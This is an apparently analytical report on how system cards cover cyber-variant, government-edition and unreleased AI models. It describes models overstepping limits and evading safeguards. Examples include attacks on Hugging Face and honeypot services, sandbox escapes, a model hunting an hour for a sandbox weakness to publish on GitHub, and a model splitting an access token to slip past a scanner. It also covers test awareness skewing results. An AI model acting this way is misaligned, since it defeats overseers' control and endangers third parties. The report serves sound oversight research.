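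OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber on 10 August, having trained it to improve its skills as well as reduce refusals. The variant beat Sol at turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits and at judging the severity of new ones. But it did worse on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributed to shorter, less detailed reports. On a harder exploitation test, Sol with Daybreak Blue came first at the standard limit of 300 turns, and the gap narrowed at 600.

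OpenAI rated GPT-5.6-Cyber High in cybersecurity but below Critical, the same rating it gave Sol. It said its tests of the variant showed too little improvement to reach Critical, but the post gives no scores from those tests, so the claim is *reported*. This rating needed better evidence than the one for GPT-5.5-Cyber because OpenAI had trained the new model on relevant skills.

The Next Web reported at the time that a system card would follow, and OpenAI promised in its post to publish one with further evaluations "at a later date". A search on 24 November 2026 found no such card, but could have missed it. Search indexes can lag by months, and the list of updates on OpenAI's safety site that day was incomplete, omitting even the main card for GPT-6 Astra.

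The delay could matter under SB 53, which makes no exception for vetted customers. If GPT-5.6-Cyber counts as a "substantially modified version" of Sol, OpenAI had to publish a transparency report by the day customers got access. The August post contains some of the required information, including the intended uses, restrictions and risk rating. It does not describe the role of outside evaluators in the risk assessment, which a large developer must also summarise.

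OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra, to selected Daybreak Red customers on 5 November. It rates both models Critical. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, a test of exploiting specified vulnerabilities, compared with 42.4% for Astra and 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*.

The models differed much more in willingness than in skill. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that on another test, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while Astra with Daybreak Blue refused them all. GPT-6 Cyber failed only one task, which implies that the test had about 20.

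| Model | Released | Main purpose of the training | Safety document |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Cyber | April 2026 | Fewer refusals, analysis of compiled programs | Unclear |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 7 May 2026 | Fewer refusals | None mentioned at launch; later status unclear |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 10 August 2026 | Fewer refusals, stronger exploitation skills | Card promised for later; none found on 24 November |
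| GPT-6 Cyber | 5 November 2026 | Finding, testing and fixing vulnerabilities | System card listed by 24 November; launch-day status unclear |

### Attacks outside the assigned target

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and code. OpenAI later said it had been testing the models internally with their cyber refusals reduced. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, but GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved.

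OpenAI then built a test called ExploitGym Honeypot, which offers the same kind of shortcut. Testers give the model a very hard hacking problem and hide a second copy of the answer in a nearby service that is easier to break into than the assigned target. The model has no authority to attack that service and should leave it alone, no matter how often its legitimate attempts fail.

OpenAI published results for the parents in September and for the Cyber models in November:

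| Model | Role | Runs with an attack on the honeypot (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Parent | 55.4, or 59.6 on a revised version |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Variant | 5.51 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Parent | 0 on both versions |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Variant | 0.07 |

The two variants, GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber, are the easiest to compare, because OpenAI presented their scores together and both ran without the safety instructions it recommends in deployment. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* gives their rates of attacking the honeypot as 5.51% and 0.07% respectively, a reduction of nearly 99%. With the safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber never attacked it. Without them, the chance of at least one attack on the wrong target over 20 tasks like those in the test would be about 68% with GPT-5.6-Cyber and 1.4% with GPT-6 Cyber. Ordinary work should carry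 less risk, since few jobs combine a nearly impossible problem with an easy forbidden shortcut.

Taken at face value, the results show that GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked the honeypot about a tenth as often as its parent, Sol, while GPT-6 Cyber attacked it slightly more often than its parent, Astra. Anyone who had assumed that GPT-5.6-Cyber inherited Sol's behaviour would have greatly overestimated how often it attacked.

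But the test conditions may have differed. In September, OpenAI selected the hardest problems, ran the models at maximum reasoning effort and switched off the production cyber safeguards. Sol solved only 0.3% of the assigned problems legitimately on the revised version. If the November test included easier problems, GPT-5.6-Cyber would have needed to cheat less often to solve them. The scoring may also have differed. On the revised test, Sol attempted an attack in 59.6% of cases and succeeded in 53.0%. The November reports refer to "exploiting" a forbidden service, which could mean only successful attacks. Easier problems might explain the fall to 5.51%, but counting only successful attacks could not explain it alone.

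The gap between Astra and GPT-6 Cyber could easily be due to chance. OpenAI does not give the number of Astra runs, but another rate it reports from this test, 0.2%, implies at least 400. If there were only 400, a model with GPT-6 Cyber's failure rate would have had a 76% chance of no failures. The figures are compatible with GPT-6 Cyber having inherited Astra's restraint, but they don't establish it, and the figures for Sol and its variant don't support that explanation. OpenAI could settle the matter by running all four models on the same problems with the same settings.

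How OpenAI trained each model also affects what its score means. OpenAI says it did not build training environments for Astra that targeted the honeypot test or reproduced the Hugging Face incident, so Astra's clean result is some evidence that it learned to stay within its authority in general. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), relaying CyberScoop, reports that training for GPT-6 Cyber "included a simulated evaluation built to mimic that incident". If the model was trained on such scenarios, its 0.07% is weaker evidence of how it would behave in unfamiliar ones. But the wording could also mean only that OpenAI ran the test during development.

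### Models that notice they are being tested

The Insider, citing The Verge, reports that OpenAI still worries that a model could recognise a test and change its behaviour, so it tries to make its tests resemble real use. Test recognition is a serious problem for the honeypot scores because, according to the Astra card, OpenAI found significantly more reasoning about grading and monitoring in the honeypot test than in simulated everyday coding. Astra's reasoning was mostly about whether the assigned problem was deliberately impossible. Sol's also covered how the honeypot had been constructed.

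Apollo Research found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at maximum effort. Given this high level of awareness and the limited time for testing, it concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. The same caution applies to GPT-6 Cyber, perhaps more strongly, because recognising decoys is a useful skill in security work.

A clean honeypot score may be a poor guide to how a model behaves in other situations. Astra never touched OpenAI's honeypot, but it went well beyond its task in another test, run by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute gave Astra difficult security challenges in a fully simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When they ruled it out more explicitly,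 the number fell to 2 of 500.

Awareness of testing complicates this result too, but in the opposite direction. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute could not yet tell how much this affected its actions. If Astra attacked only when it recognized that the environment was simulated, the 12% would overstate the danger. Because awareness can make a model look safer in one test and more dangerous in another, a developer cannot correct for it by adding a margin to every score.

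The fall from 12% to 0.4% suggests that clear instructions help, as does GPT-6 Cyber's clean result with its safety instructions. A customer can therefore reduce the risk considerably by stating exactly which systems the model may touch, as OpenAI recommends.

### One Anthropic card for two sets of safeguards

In Anthropic's June 2026 card, the permissive model is Claude Mythos 5 and the public one is Claude Fable 5. Because they share weights, they are more like Daybreak Blue and standard Sol than like GPT-5.6-Cyber and Sol. Anthropic's main alignment assessment covered Mythos 5, and most of the alignment findings for Fable 5 are carried over from it. OpenAI did the reverse in the summer of 2026, when it published extensive tests of Sol without telling customers of GPT-5.6-Cyber how far the results applied to that model.

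Anthropic's order makes more sense because findings about the less protected version usually give a conservative estimate of the risks of the more protected one, whose added classifiers tend to stop harmful behaviour. Applying findings in the other direction could understate the risks. Even in Anthropic's order, the findings don't carry over perfectly, because Fable 5 can pass requests to an older model that behaves differently.

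OpenAI could not have copied this arrangement exactly. GPT-5.6-Cyber needed its own tests because it had different weights from Sol and came out a month after Sol's full card. But OpenAI could have published those tests as an appendix to Sol's card, as it later did for the dots agents in Astra's card.

Google competes for the same security customers and has its own cyber variant, Flash Cyber. It is unclear whether Google retrained the parent model's weights or only loosened the filters, and whether it tested the variant's behaviour separately. How far the parent model's findings apply to Flash Cyber depends on both answers.

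### Whether vetting justifies publishing less

OpenAI's handling of GPT-5.6-Cyber is consistent with the view that vetting customers entitles it to publish less, although it does not argue this in its announcements. The view has some merit. OpenAI checks the identity of Daybreak customers, monitors their use and requires them to accept legal conditions. Since 1 September it has also required individual accounts to use hardware security keys. It can warn these customers privately if it finds a problem, and a detailed public account of what the model can break into might help attackers.

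Delay is also risky, because a team that waits two months for a system card may leave a serious flaw unpatched in the meantime. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that some researchers think even the limits on Daybreak Blue put them behind attackers who use open models with the guardrails removed.

Daybreak's users are vetted, but OpenAI says they include thousands of security professionals, and it is subsidising access for some government agencies. Rare failures are much more likely to occur in a programme of this size than in a preview for a handful of laboratories.

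The stronger objection, as with GPT-Rosalind-5.5, is that vetting customers does not protect against misalignment. A cyber model can attack the wrong server while carrying out an honest customer's request. The Hugging Face incident happened during OpenAI's own testing, so stricter vetting would not have prevented it. OpenAI lists both misuse and misalignment as risks of running models with reduced safeguards.

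OpenAI has other protections against that risk, but some depend on the customer. In August it "strongly" encouraged, but did not require, Daybreak users to turn on auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions before they run. It also recommends sandboxes, but Help Net Security reports that in controlled tests, agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other OpenAI models escaped from isolated virtual environments and ran code on the host computers. OpenAI used the findings to strengthen its own systems, but a customer with an ordinary sandbox has reason to want more than one barrier. To decide how many barriers to use, the customer needs to know how often the model leaves its assigned task.

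Telling customers privately would not be enough, because the people most exposed are often outsiders. Customers accept some risk when they sign up for Daybreak, but the owner of a server that the model attacks by mistake has not agreed to any and would never see a private briefing. The worry that disclosure would help attackers is also much weaker here. A criminal might be able to use a list of the software a model can exploit, but would have no use for the percentage of runs in which it attacked a planted decoy.

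Vetting can therefore justify withholding some capability details, but is a poor reason to withhold alignment results. GPT-5.6-Cyber's out-of-bounds rate of 5.51% appeared in the launch coverage of its successor, 87 days after the first customers got access. UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating* reports that OpenAI opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to all Daybreak Red customers that day. The honeypot test may not have been ready in August, because OpenAI developed it only after the July incident. But by 3 September OpenAI had published results for Sol and Astra, and it could have run GPT-5.6-Cyber on the same problems then.

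## Government and enterprise editions

A government edition's name is a poor guide to how the model differs from the public one. ChatGPT Gov gives agencies OpenAI's ordinary models in a secure cloud, whereas Claude Gov is a set of models that Anthropic trained differently from its public ones. How much of the public model's system card still applies depends on which of three arrangements the customer has.

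In a *hosted* edition, the customer uses the standard model in a secure environment. The capability and alignment findings in the standard model's system card should carry over if the tools and settings match. In a *relaxed* edition, the weights stay the same but the developer loosens the filters or usage rules, so the card no longer describes the safeguards correctly. A *retrained* edition is a new model because its weights are different.

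### Where the known products fit

ChatGPT Gov is an edition of ChatGPT that government agencies can host in their own Microsoft Azure cloud. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* (2025) presents it as a way to streamline agencies' access to the company's frontier models. Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT Gov for federal agency use* (2025) reports that it has the same capabilities as the public model. However, an agency that hosts it may take over some of the monitoring that OpenAI does for other customers, so the part of a system card that covers monitoring may not apply.

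Five months later, OpenAI (2025) also began offering "custom models for national security" on a limited basis. It did not say what it customises, so these could be relaxed or retrained editions.

Google's Gemini for Government, announced in August 2025, appears to be mainly a hosted edition. xAI's Grok for Government includes both the company's commercial models and custom ones for national security. *Anthropic sues Pentagon over AI blacklisting* (Tom's Hardware) reports, without naming a source, that xAI has clearance for classified Pentagon systems.

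In November 2024, Meta began allowing US national security agencies and their contractors to use its Llama models, although its general usage policy banned military uses. Anyone with Llama's weights can retrain the model, so an agency could do this without Meta's involvement. Meta's safety tests would then cover only the model as it was before retraining.

More retrained editions may exist. In 2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic planned to use its agreement to build prototypes fine-tuned on defence data.

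### Claude Gov

Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025, about three months after the Pentagon started using it. Anthropic says in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* that the models are better at understanding intelligence documents, important languages and dialects, and cybersecurity data, and that they "refuse less when engaging with classified information". A person familiar with the product told Nextgov/FCW that the models can operate in top secret environments (*Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*, 2025).

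Anthropic didn't explain in the announcement how it made the models. Nine months later, in a lawsuit, its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) described a "custom fine-tuned version" of Claude for classified networks. Anthropic also said that Claude Gov is less likely to refuse requests about military operations and threat analysis, so the change in refusals isn't limited to classified documents.

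On safety, Anthropic wrote only that the Claude Gov models "underwent the same rigorous safety testing as all of our Claude models". It gave no results, so the implied claim that they are as safe as other Claude models is *reported* at best. It is also unclear what "the same" testing means for a model that refuses less by design. If a refusal test includes requests that Claude Gov is supposed to accept, it should score worse than its parent model, unless Anthropic changed the test or the pass mark.

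Anthropic didn't name Claude Gov's parent model in the announcement, so readers cannot tell which system card to consult. A search on 24 November 2026 found no public system card for Claude Gov itself.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from Claude, also raises doubt about how far the company's alignment findings carry over to Claude Gov. Anthropic wrote it for "mainline, general-access" models and says that some specialised models "don't fully fit" it, but does not say whether Claude Gov is one of them. If it is, a system card's results on how well Claude follows the constitution would be a poor guide to Claude Gov.

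### What the lawsuit revealed

The lawsuit arose from a dispute over usage rules. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In February and March 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. On 27 August a federal judge ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Anthropic had filed two cases, as Lawfare noted, so the ruling did not necessarily end the dispute.

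The ruling, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), contains more about Claude Gov's safeguards than Anthropic's announcement did:

| | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Detects harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervenes | Records risk scores for prompts but cannot intervene |
| Anthropic's access to risk scores | Not discussed | None |
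| Usage rules | General policy | Also allow foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection |
| Enforcement of usage rules | Contract, supported by monitoring | Contract only |

A commercial system card therefore greatly overstates Anthropic's ability to stop misuse of Claude Gov. The company cannot see the department's prompts either, so it may not learn about new kinds of failure. Suppose Claude Gov ran a million sessions a month and seriously misbehaved in 0.01% of them, the rate OpenAI measured for GPT-5.5 in simulated coding sessions. There would be 100 such cases a month, and Anthropic would hear of them only if its customers noticed and reported them.

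The department had justified the designation partly by warning that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model after delivering it. It has to train a replacement to make changes. This protects the department from interference, but it also prevents Anthropic from quickly fixing a dangerous fault.

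The court filings also contain a limitation that belongs in a system card. Anthropic says it has not trained or tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight, and did not develop Claude Gov for that purpose.

The public documents on usage rules were also less informative than the court record. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) explains that contracts with government customers may include tailored restrictions, and gives the example of foreign intelligence analysis. The court's account includes the permission for offensive cyber operations, which matters more to a reader assessing risk.

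One incident in the case shows why agencies want special editions. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model suitable for the agency's work. It is unclear from the ruling how they did this, so the agency may have received a relaxed edition or a different model.

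Agencies can also use powerful models that are not government editions. In April 2026, Anthropic briefed officials on its new Mythos model and later gave government partners access. The public knows much more about the Mythos line than about Claude Gov because Anthropic published a full system card for Mythos 5 in June.

### OpenAI's classified deployment

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on 27 February 2026, the day Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says OpenAI will provide its models only through the cloud, run its own classifiers, and involve staff with security clearances. It also says the company won't supply "guardrails off" or "non-safety trained" models. This rules out the most relaxed editions but not a model retrained to refuse less, so it is unclear whether the department gets the same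 weights as the public.

OpenAI claimed that other companies had "reduced or removed" their guardrails for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. The court record partly supports this for Claude Gov, since the model's monitor cannot block anything. OpenAI should have a better chance of noticing misuse under its own arrangement.

OpenAI's confidence that its safeguards will prevent mass surveillance of Americans is based on reasoning, since it gave no figures on how often its classifiers recognise prohibited requests. Recognising them is difficult because a request to match names across two databases can look the same whether the people are foreign suspects or ordinary Americans. OpenAI also relies on the contract, which it amended on 2 March to ban deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies.

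Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more critical, telling employees that OpenAI's "safety layer" was "safety theater", according to a press report that the court describes. Test results on realistic surveillance requests would help settle the disagreement, and OpenAI could publish overall rates without revealing the requests.

### Enterprise configurations

Companies can also change a model's safeguards or training without getting a product with a new name. Each change affects different parts of the parent's card:

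| Change | Findings that should still apply | Findings that may no longer apply |
|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention | Capabilities, alignment, refusals, filters that work in real time | Later review of conversations, detection of misuse over several days |
| Looser or custom filters | Capabilities and alignment measured without filters | Classifier results, tests of the complete product |
| Training on the customer's data | Upper limits on capabilities unrelated to the new data | Refusals, alignment, capabilities in the customer's field |

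Under zero data retention, the developer does not keep the customer's prompts and answers after processing them. OpenAI has told API customers that this setting keeps their content out of its abuse-monitoring logs. Customers can therefore learn that a safeguard has changed, but they must work out for themselves which statements in the system card depended on it. An honest company may lose little from this, but if a criminal steals its access key, the developer has less evidence for detecting or investigating the misuse.

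Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, approved users can apply for "adjusted safeguards" in cybersecurity and the life sciences. How well the system card describes a customer's model depends on which safeguards Anthropic adjusts. For example, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share weights, so if Anthropic removed Fable 5's cyber classifiers for a customer, the card's Mythos 5 results would describe that customer's model better than its Fable 5 results.

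Models that the developer custom-trains need the most new evidence, because the fine-tuning experiments found that even harmless data can weaken refusals. A customer should ask the developer to repeat at least the refusal and alignment tests on the finished model. These contracts are usually private, so outsiders can't check whether they require such tests or warn that the parent model's results may not apply. SB 53 could still require a public report on a custom model with only one customer.

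### The case for secrecy

Governments have good reasons to keep some facts about their models secret. A list of the languages in which a model improved most could reveal which countries an agency is watching. Detailed cyber results could show an adversary which attacks to expect, and realistic test questions may contain classified material. An adversary who knew what made a military model refuse could try to trigger refusals during an operation, for instance by planting phrases in documents the model will read.

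As with the Cyber models, these arguments can justify withholding capability details but not alignment results from unclassified tasks. For government models, they can also justify withholding the exact limits of refusals. The general design of the safeguards doesn't seem to need secrecy, since the court described Claude Gov's monitoring in a public ruling.

Secrecy can also harm people outside the agency. If an intelligence model wrongly links someone to a terrorist group, that person may never learn that an AI system was involved, so complaints are unlikely to reveal the problem. Testing before deployment matters more because such errors are hard to discover afterwards.

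### Disclosure short of a public card

One option is to let government evaluators see what the public cannot. Each time the department wants to deploy a new Claude model, the department and outside cloud providers test it before approving it. They use prompts that imitate real tasks and compare the answers with those of other models and people. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises these tests, so they are more independent than most of the evidence in a system card. However, the ruling does not mention tests for deception, and the department, as the customer, may care more about whether the model is useful than about its effects on outsiders.

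A government body that isn't buying the model would be a better evaluator. Anthropic says that in 2024 it became the first frontier developer to work with the Department of Energy on evaluating a model in a top secret environment. The department began using Claude Gov only in March 2025, so the 2024 evaluation may have covered a different model. It still shows that outside testing is possible at this level of secrecy.

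Civilian agencies can also require information from sellers. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), guidance from the White House budget director, tells agencies to request the usage policy and a model, system or data card whenever they buy a language model. They may also ask about safety filters, training, test results, and changes made by a reseller, such as fine-tuning or extra classifiers. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) turned this guidance into mandatory purchasing rules, including documentation standards.

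These requests could reveal how an edition differs from its parent, but they are meant to check for political bias and factual accuracy. An agency can follow the rules without asking whether a model deceives its users or exceeds its instructions. The memo doesn't require the card to describe the edition on sale, so a seller might provide the parent's card instead. Because the memo exempts national security systems and only encourages agencies to apply the rules to them where practicable, Claude Gov's main users have the weakest duty to request this information.

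A developer could also publish a summary without the sensitive details. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Gov is an example, but it has only one sentence on testing, which is too little to be much use. SB 53 offers a better approach, because it lets developers redact published reports to protect national security but requires them to describe what they removed and why, as far as secrecy allows. A redacted report on Claude Gov could name the parent model, list the tests Anthropic repeated, and give alignment results from unclassified tasks.

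Finally, a developer can include the model in a company-wide risk report. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report assesses catastrophic risk from its AI systems and includes a list of all Claude models and a redacted appendix. It is unclear whether the list or the appendix covers Claude Gov. Even if one does, an overall risk rating would not show whether Claude Gov behaves differently from commercial Claude.

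## Unreleased reasoning models announced through competition and research results

Customers can test Claude Gov themselves, but developers also publish results, such as a contest score or a mathematical proof, from models that nobody outside the company can use. The announcement, the model's use by staff and its release to customers can be months apart. Developers usually publish a system card only at release, so until then the public may know what the model can do but not how it behaves.

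### The Olympiad results of July 2025

On 19 July 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that the model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 of 42 points. It worked without internet access or tools in two sessions of four and a half hours each, and three former Olympiad winners graded its proofs.

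Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who stressed that the model's methods were not specific to the task. This generality made the result more impressive and more relevant to safety, because a general reasoning model may have become better at hacking or biology as well as mathematics.

Wei said that OpenAI did not plan to release the Olympiad model in the coming months and that GPT-5 was a separate model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). His colleague Jerry Tworek thought a release was possible by the end of the year. It is unclear which released model, if any, is based on the Olympiad model. A search on 24 November 2026 found no safety document for it.

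The closest thing to a system card for the Olympiad model was the one for ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI published two days before announcing the Olympiad model. Tworek said that the same reinforcement learning system had helped train both models, and OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology. But a shared training system is much weaker evidence than shared weights, so outsiders could not confidently apply the agent's results to the Olympiad model.

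The system also helped train a model that came second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals, a programming contest, after writing code for nearly ten hours without a break. Such persistence is relevant to long-range autonomy, which OpenAI said in February 2026 it had no robust way to measure. Optimising a program falls far short of carrying out a cyberattack, but it would have been useful to know how the model behaved during the contest.

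Google announced its own gold medal on 21 July 2025, for an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think. On 1 August it released Deep Think to paying subscribers and published a model card. Google said at the launch that the product was a faster variation of the Olympiad model and reached only bronze level in Google's own tests. It gave the gold-medal version to a small group of mathematicians.

Google identified a released, weaker variant of its model and published a card for it within 11 days, which is much better than OpenAI did. But the mathematicians had the stronger parent model, and findings about a weaker variant are a poor basis for setting an upper limit on what its parent can do.

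The same gap can appear when a company shows a model before releasing it. According to The Decoder, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning benchmark, found that the final o3 did worse than the preview version the foundation had tested earlier. Customers may get a less capable model than the one announced, while the more capable version stays inside the company without its own system card.

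### OpenAI's mathematics announcements in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI regularly announced results from unreleased models. In February, *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) described an unnamed "internal model" that had attempted ten research-level problems. In May the company announced that an unreleased model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing claim in geometry.

The next announcement, on 1 August, named the model. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company as saying the results came from "an internal version of Astra, our next major model".

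OpenAI warned on 7 August that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. It confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* on 1 September and published the full system card on 3 September, 33 days after the mathematical results. The launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model had already helped solve open mathematical problems, so the released model clearly descends from the one that produced those results. None of the card's main headings up to the risk assessment is about mathematics. The model may have had more training between August and its release, in which case the card describes a later version than the one that did the mathematics.

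Five days after Astra's release, OpenAI announced a much larger result from another internal model. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to solve a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow by showing that a smooth flow can break down in finite time. OpenAI described the model as "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". It had been training the model only since 28 August and launched the first agents about four days later.

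The group that found the proof included about 10,000 agents working at once, and it took about 88 hours. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message one another. OpenAI wrote one sentence about protections during this work, stating that the agents ran under the "same strict safeguards" as in its other tests of frontier models, including monitoring and isolation. This claim is *asserted*, because OpenAI gives no test result or reason to believe that safeguards used on earlier models would contain a more capable one.

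OpenAI also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model partway through. Any alignment test done before the launch would have covered only the earlier version, unless OpenAI repeated it within days.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published on 6 October, presented results from the same internal model. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports 722 manuscripts covering 372 families of results. OpenAI wrote that it was "working to responsibly release the model" but did not name it. Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare* reports that OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October.

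The table summarises what OpenAI had published on each model by 24 November 2026:

| First result announced | Safety information at the time | Released descendant |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | None found | Unclear |
| First Proof problems, February 2026 | None found | Unclear |
| Erdős conjecture, May 2026 | None found; post on incidents in July | Unclear |
| Ten open problems, 1 August 2026 | None found; warning six days later | GPT-6 Astra, with a full card |
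| Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | One sentence on safeguards | Unclear |

Other developers have also reported mathematical results from unreleased versions of their models, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).

GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, is an obvious candidate to be a descendant of the Navier–Stokes model, but OpenAI's launch summary does not establish a connection. thezvi quotes OpenAI as calling it the company's "first externally released model" to meet the High threshold for AI self-improvement, which leaves open whether an internal model met it earlier.

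### More detail about the proofs than the agents

Outside scrutiny of the Navier–Stokes announcement focused on the mathematics. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but found it very hard to learn from. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, criticised "misaligned goals" between AI companies and their profession.

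OpenAI responded by setting up an independent mathematics advisory group. The group urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind each result. It does not advise OpenAI on the pace of its internal work.

The October release met some of these requests. OpenAI published ten summaries of the model's reasoning and estimated that an average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems in total, so readers can compare the successes with the number of attempts.

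Similar figures would be just as useful for safety. OpenAI could have stated how many agent sessions its monitors reviewed, how many they stopped, and why. It published neither count with either announcement, although it said it had monitored the Navier–Stokes agents throughout.

### The long-horizon model that OpenAI paused

The Erdős result shows what an announcement can leave out. On 20 July 2026, about two months after announcing the result, OpenAI published its post on the long-running model whose internal use it had paused. The post identifies this model as the "internal general-purpose model" that had disproved the conjecture. It does not give the model a product name, link it to any release, or date the pause.

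In one incident, staff had the model compete in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. They told it to post its results only on the company's Slack. The contest's instructions were to submit through GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. Its sandbox should have blocked the upload. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox and found one.

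OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record submissions cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 that built on its idea. The leak seems to have been harmless and perhaps even useful, but it showed that a model with no outside users could still publish outside the company against its instructions.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the server that graded them. A scanner blocked its first attempt after detecting an access token. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran. It wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

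OpenAI built new tests from these incidents, trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions and can pause a session. OpenAI reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions when it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, but it gives no rates.

OpenAI rated every action the safeguards missed as low severity. In one, the model explored other machines running under its user's account without a good reason, and tried and failed to enter some that belonged to other employees. An outside assessor might have rated that as more severe, since entering colleagues' machines is an early step in many real attacks.

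OpenAI then restored limited access and wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards in the several weeks since. The Hugging Face attack took place a week before the post appeared, during tests that included an unreleased model. OpenAI does not discuss the attack in the post, and it is unclear whether the two unreleased models were the same.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported, according to Reuters, that the company was shelving the release. According to press reports and brief company statements, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Without a failure rate, readers cannot tell whether it was slightly or much worse than GPT-6 Astra.

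Cancelling the release was the right response to such a result and shows that internal testing can stop a product. But system cards mostly describe models that a developer considered safe enough to release, so someone who reads only the cards will underestimate how often training produces a model that acts outside its limits.

OpenAI's website lists the releases of GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, but no GPT-6.1 Astra. The next Astra was GPT-6.2, and it is unclear whether OpenAI built it from the shelved model. If it did, GPT-6.2 Astra's parent model failed the tests, and customers should be able to see how GPT-6.2 Astra performs on them. The alignment summary that thezvi quotes compares GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, the last version customers had. That comparison would not show whether OpenAI had fixed the problems in the unreleased version.

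### Is a research result a deployment?

A developer can reasonably argue that a research result is not a product. No customer can misuse an unreleased model, so refusal rates and jailbreak tests matter less. The model may also change from week to week, as the Navier–Stokes model did, so a full card could be out of date before it was published. California's law is broadly consistent with this reasoning, since it requires public reports only on deployed models.

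Waiting for a system card could also keep important news from the public. OpenAI said it published the Navier–Stokes result partly to inform the world about the pace of AI progress. If a company had to finish a long safety report before announcing a result, it might decide not to announce it.

This defence works well for the 2025 Olympiad. The model completed two exam sessions without tools or internet access, so it had little opportunity to cause harm during the test, and the announcement did not by itself make the model more dangerous.

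It works much less well for thousands of agents that can run code. Suppose each of 10,000 agents had a 0.01% chance of serious misbehaviour, the rate OpenAI measured for GPT-5.5 in simulated coding sessions. If the agents acted independently, the chance that at least one misbehaved seriously would be about 63%. The true figure could be higher or lower, because the agents worked for longer than a coding session, shared ideas and ran on a different model.

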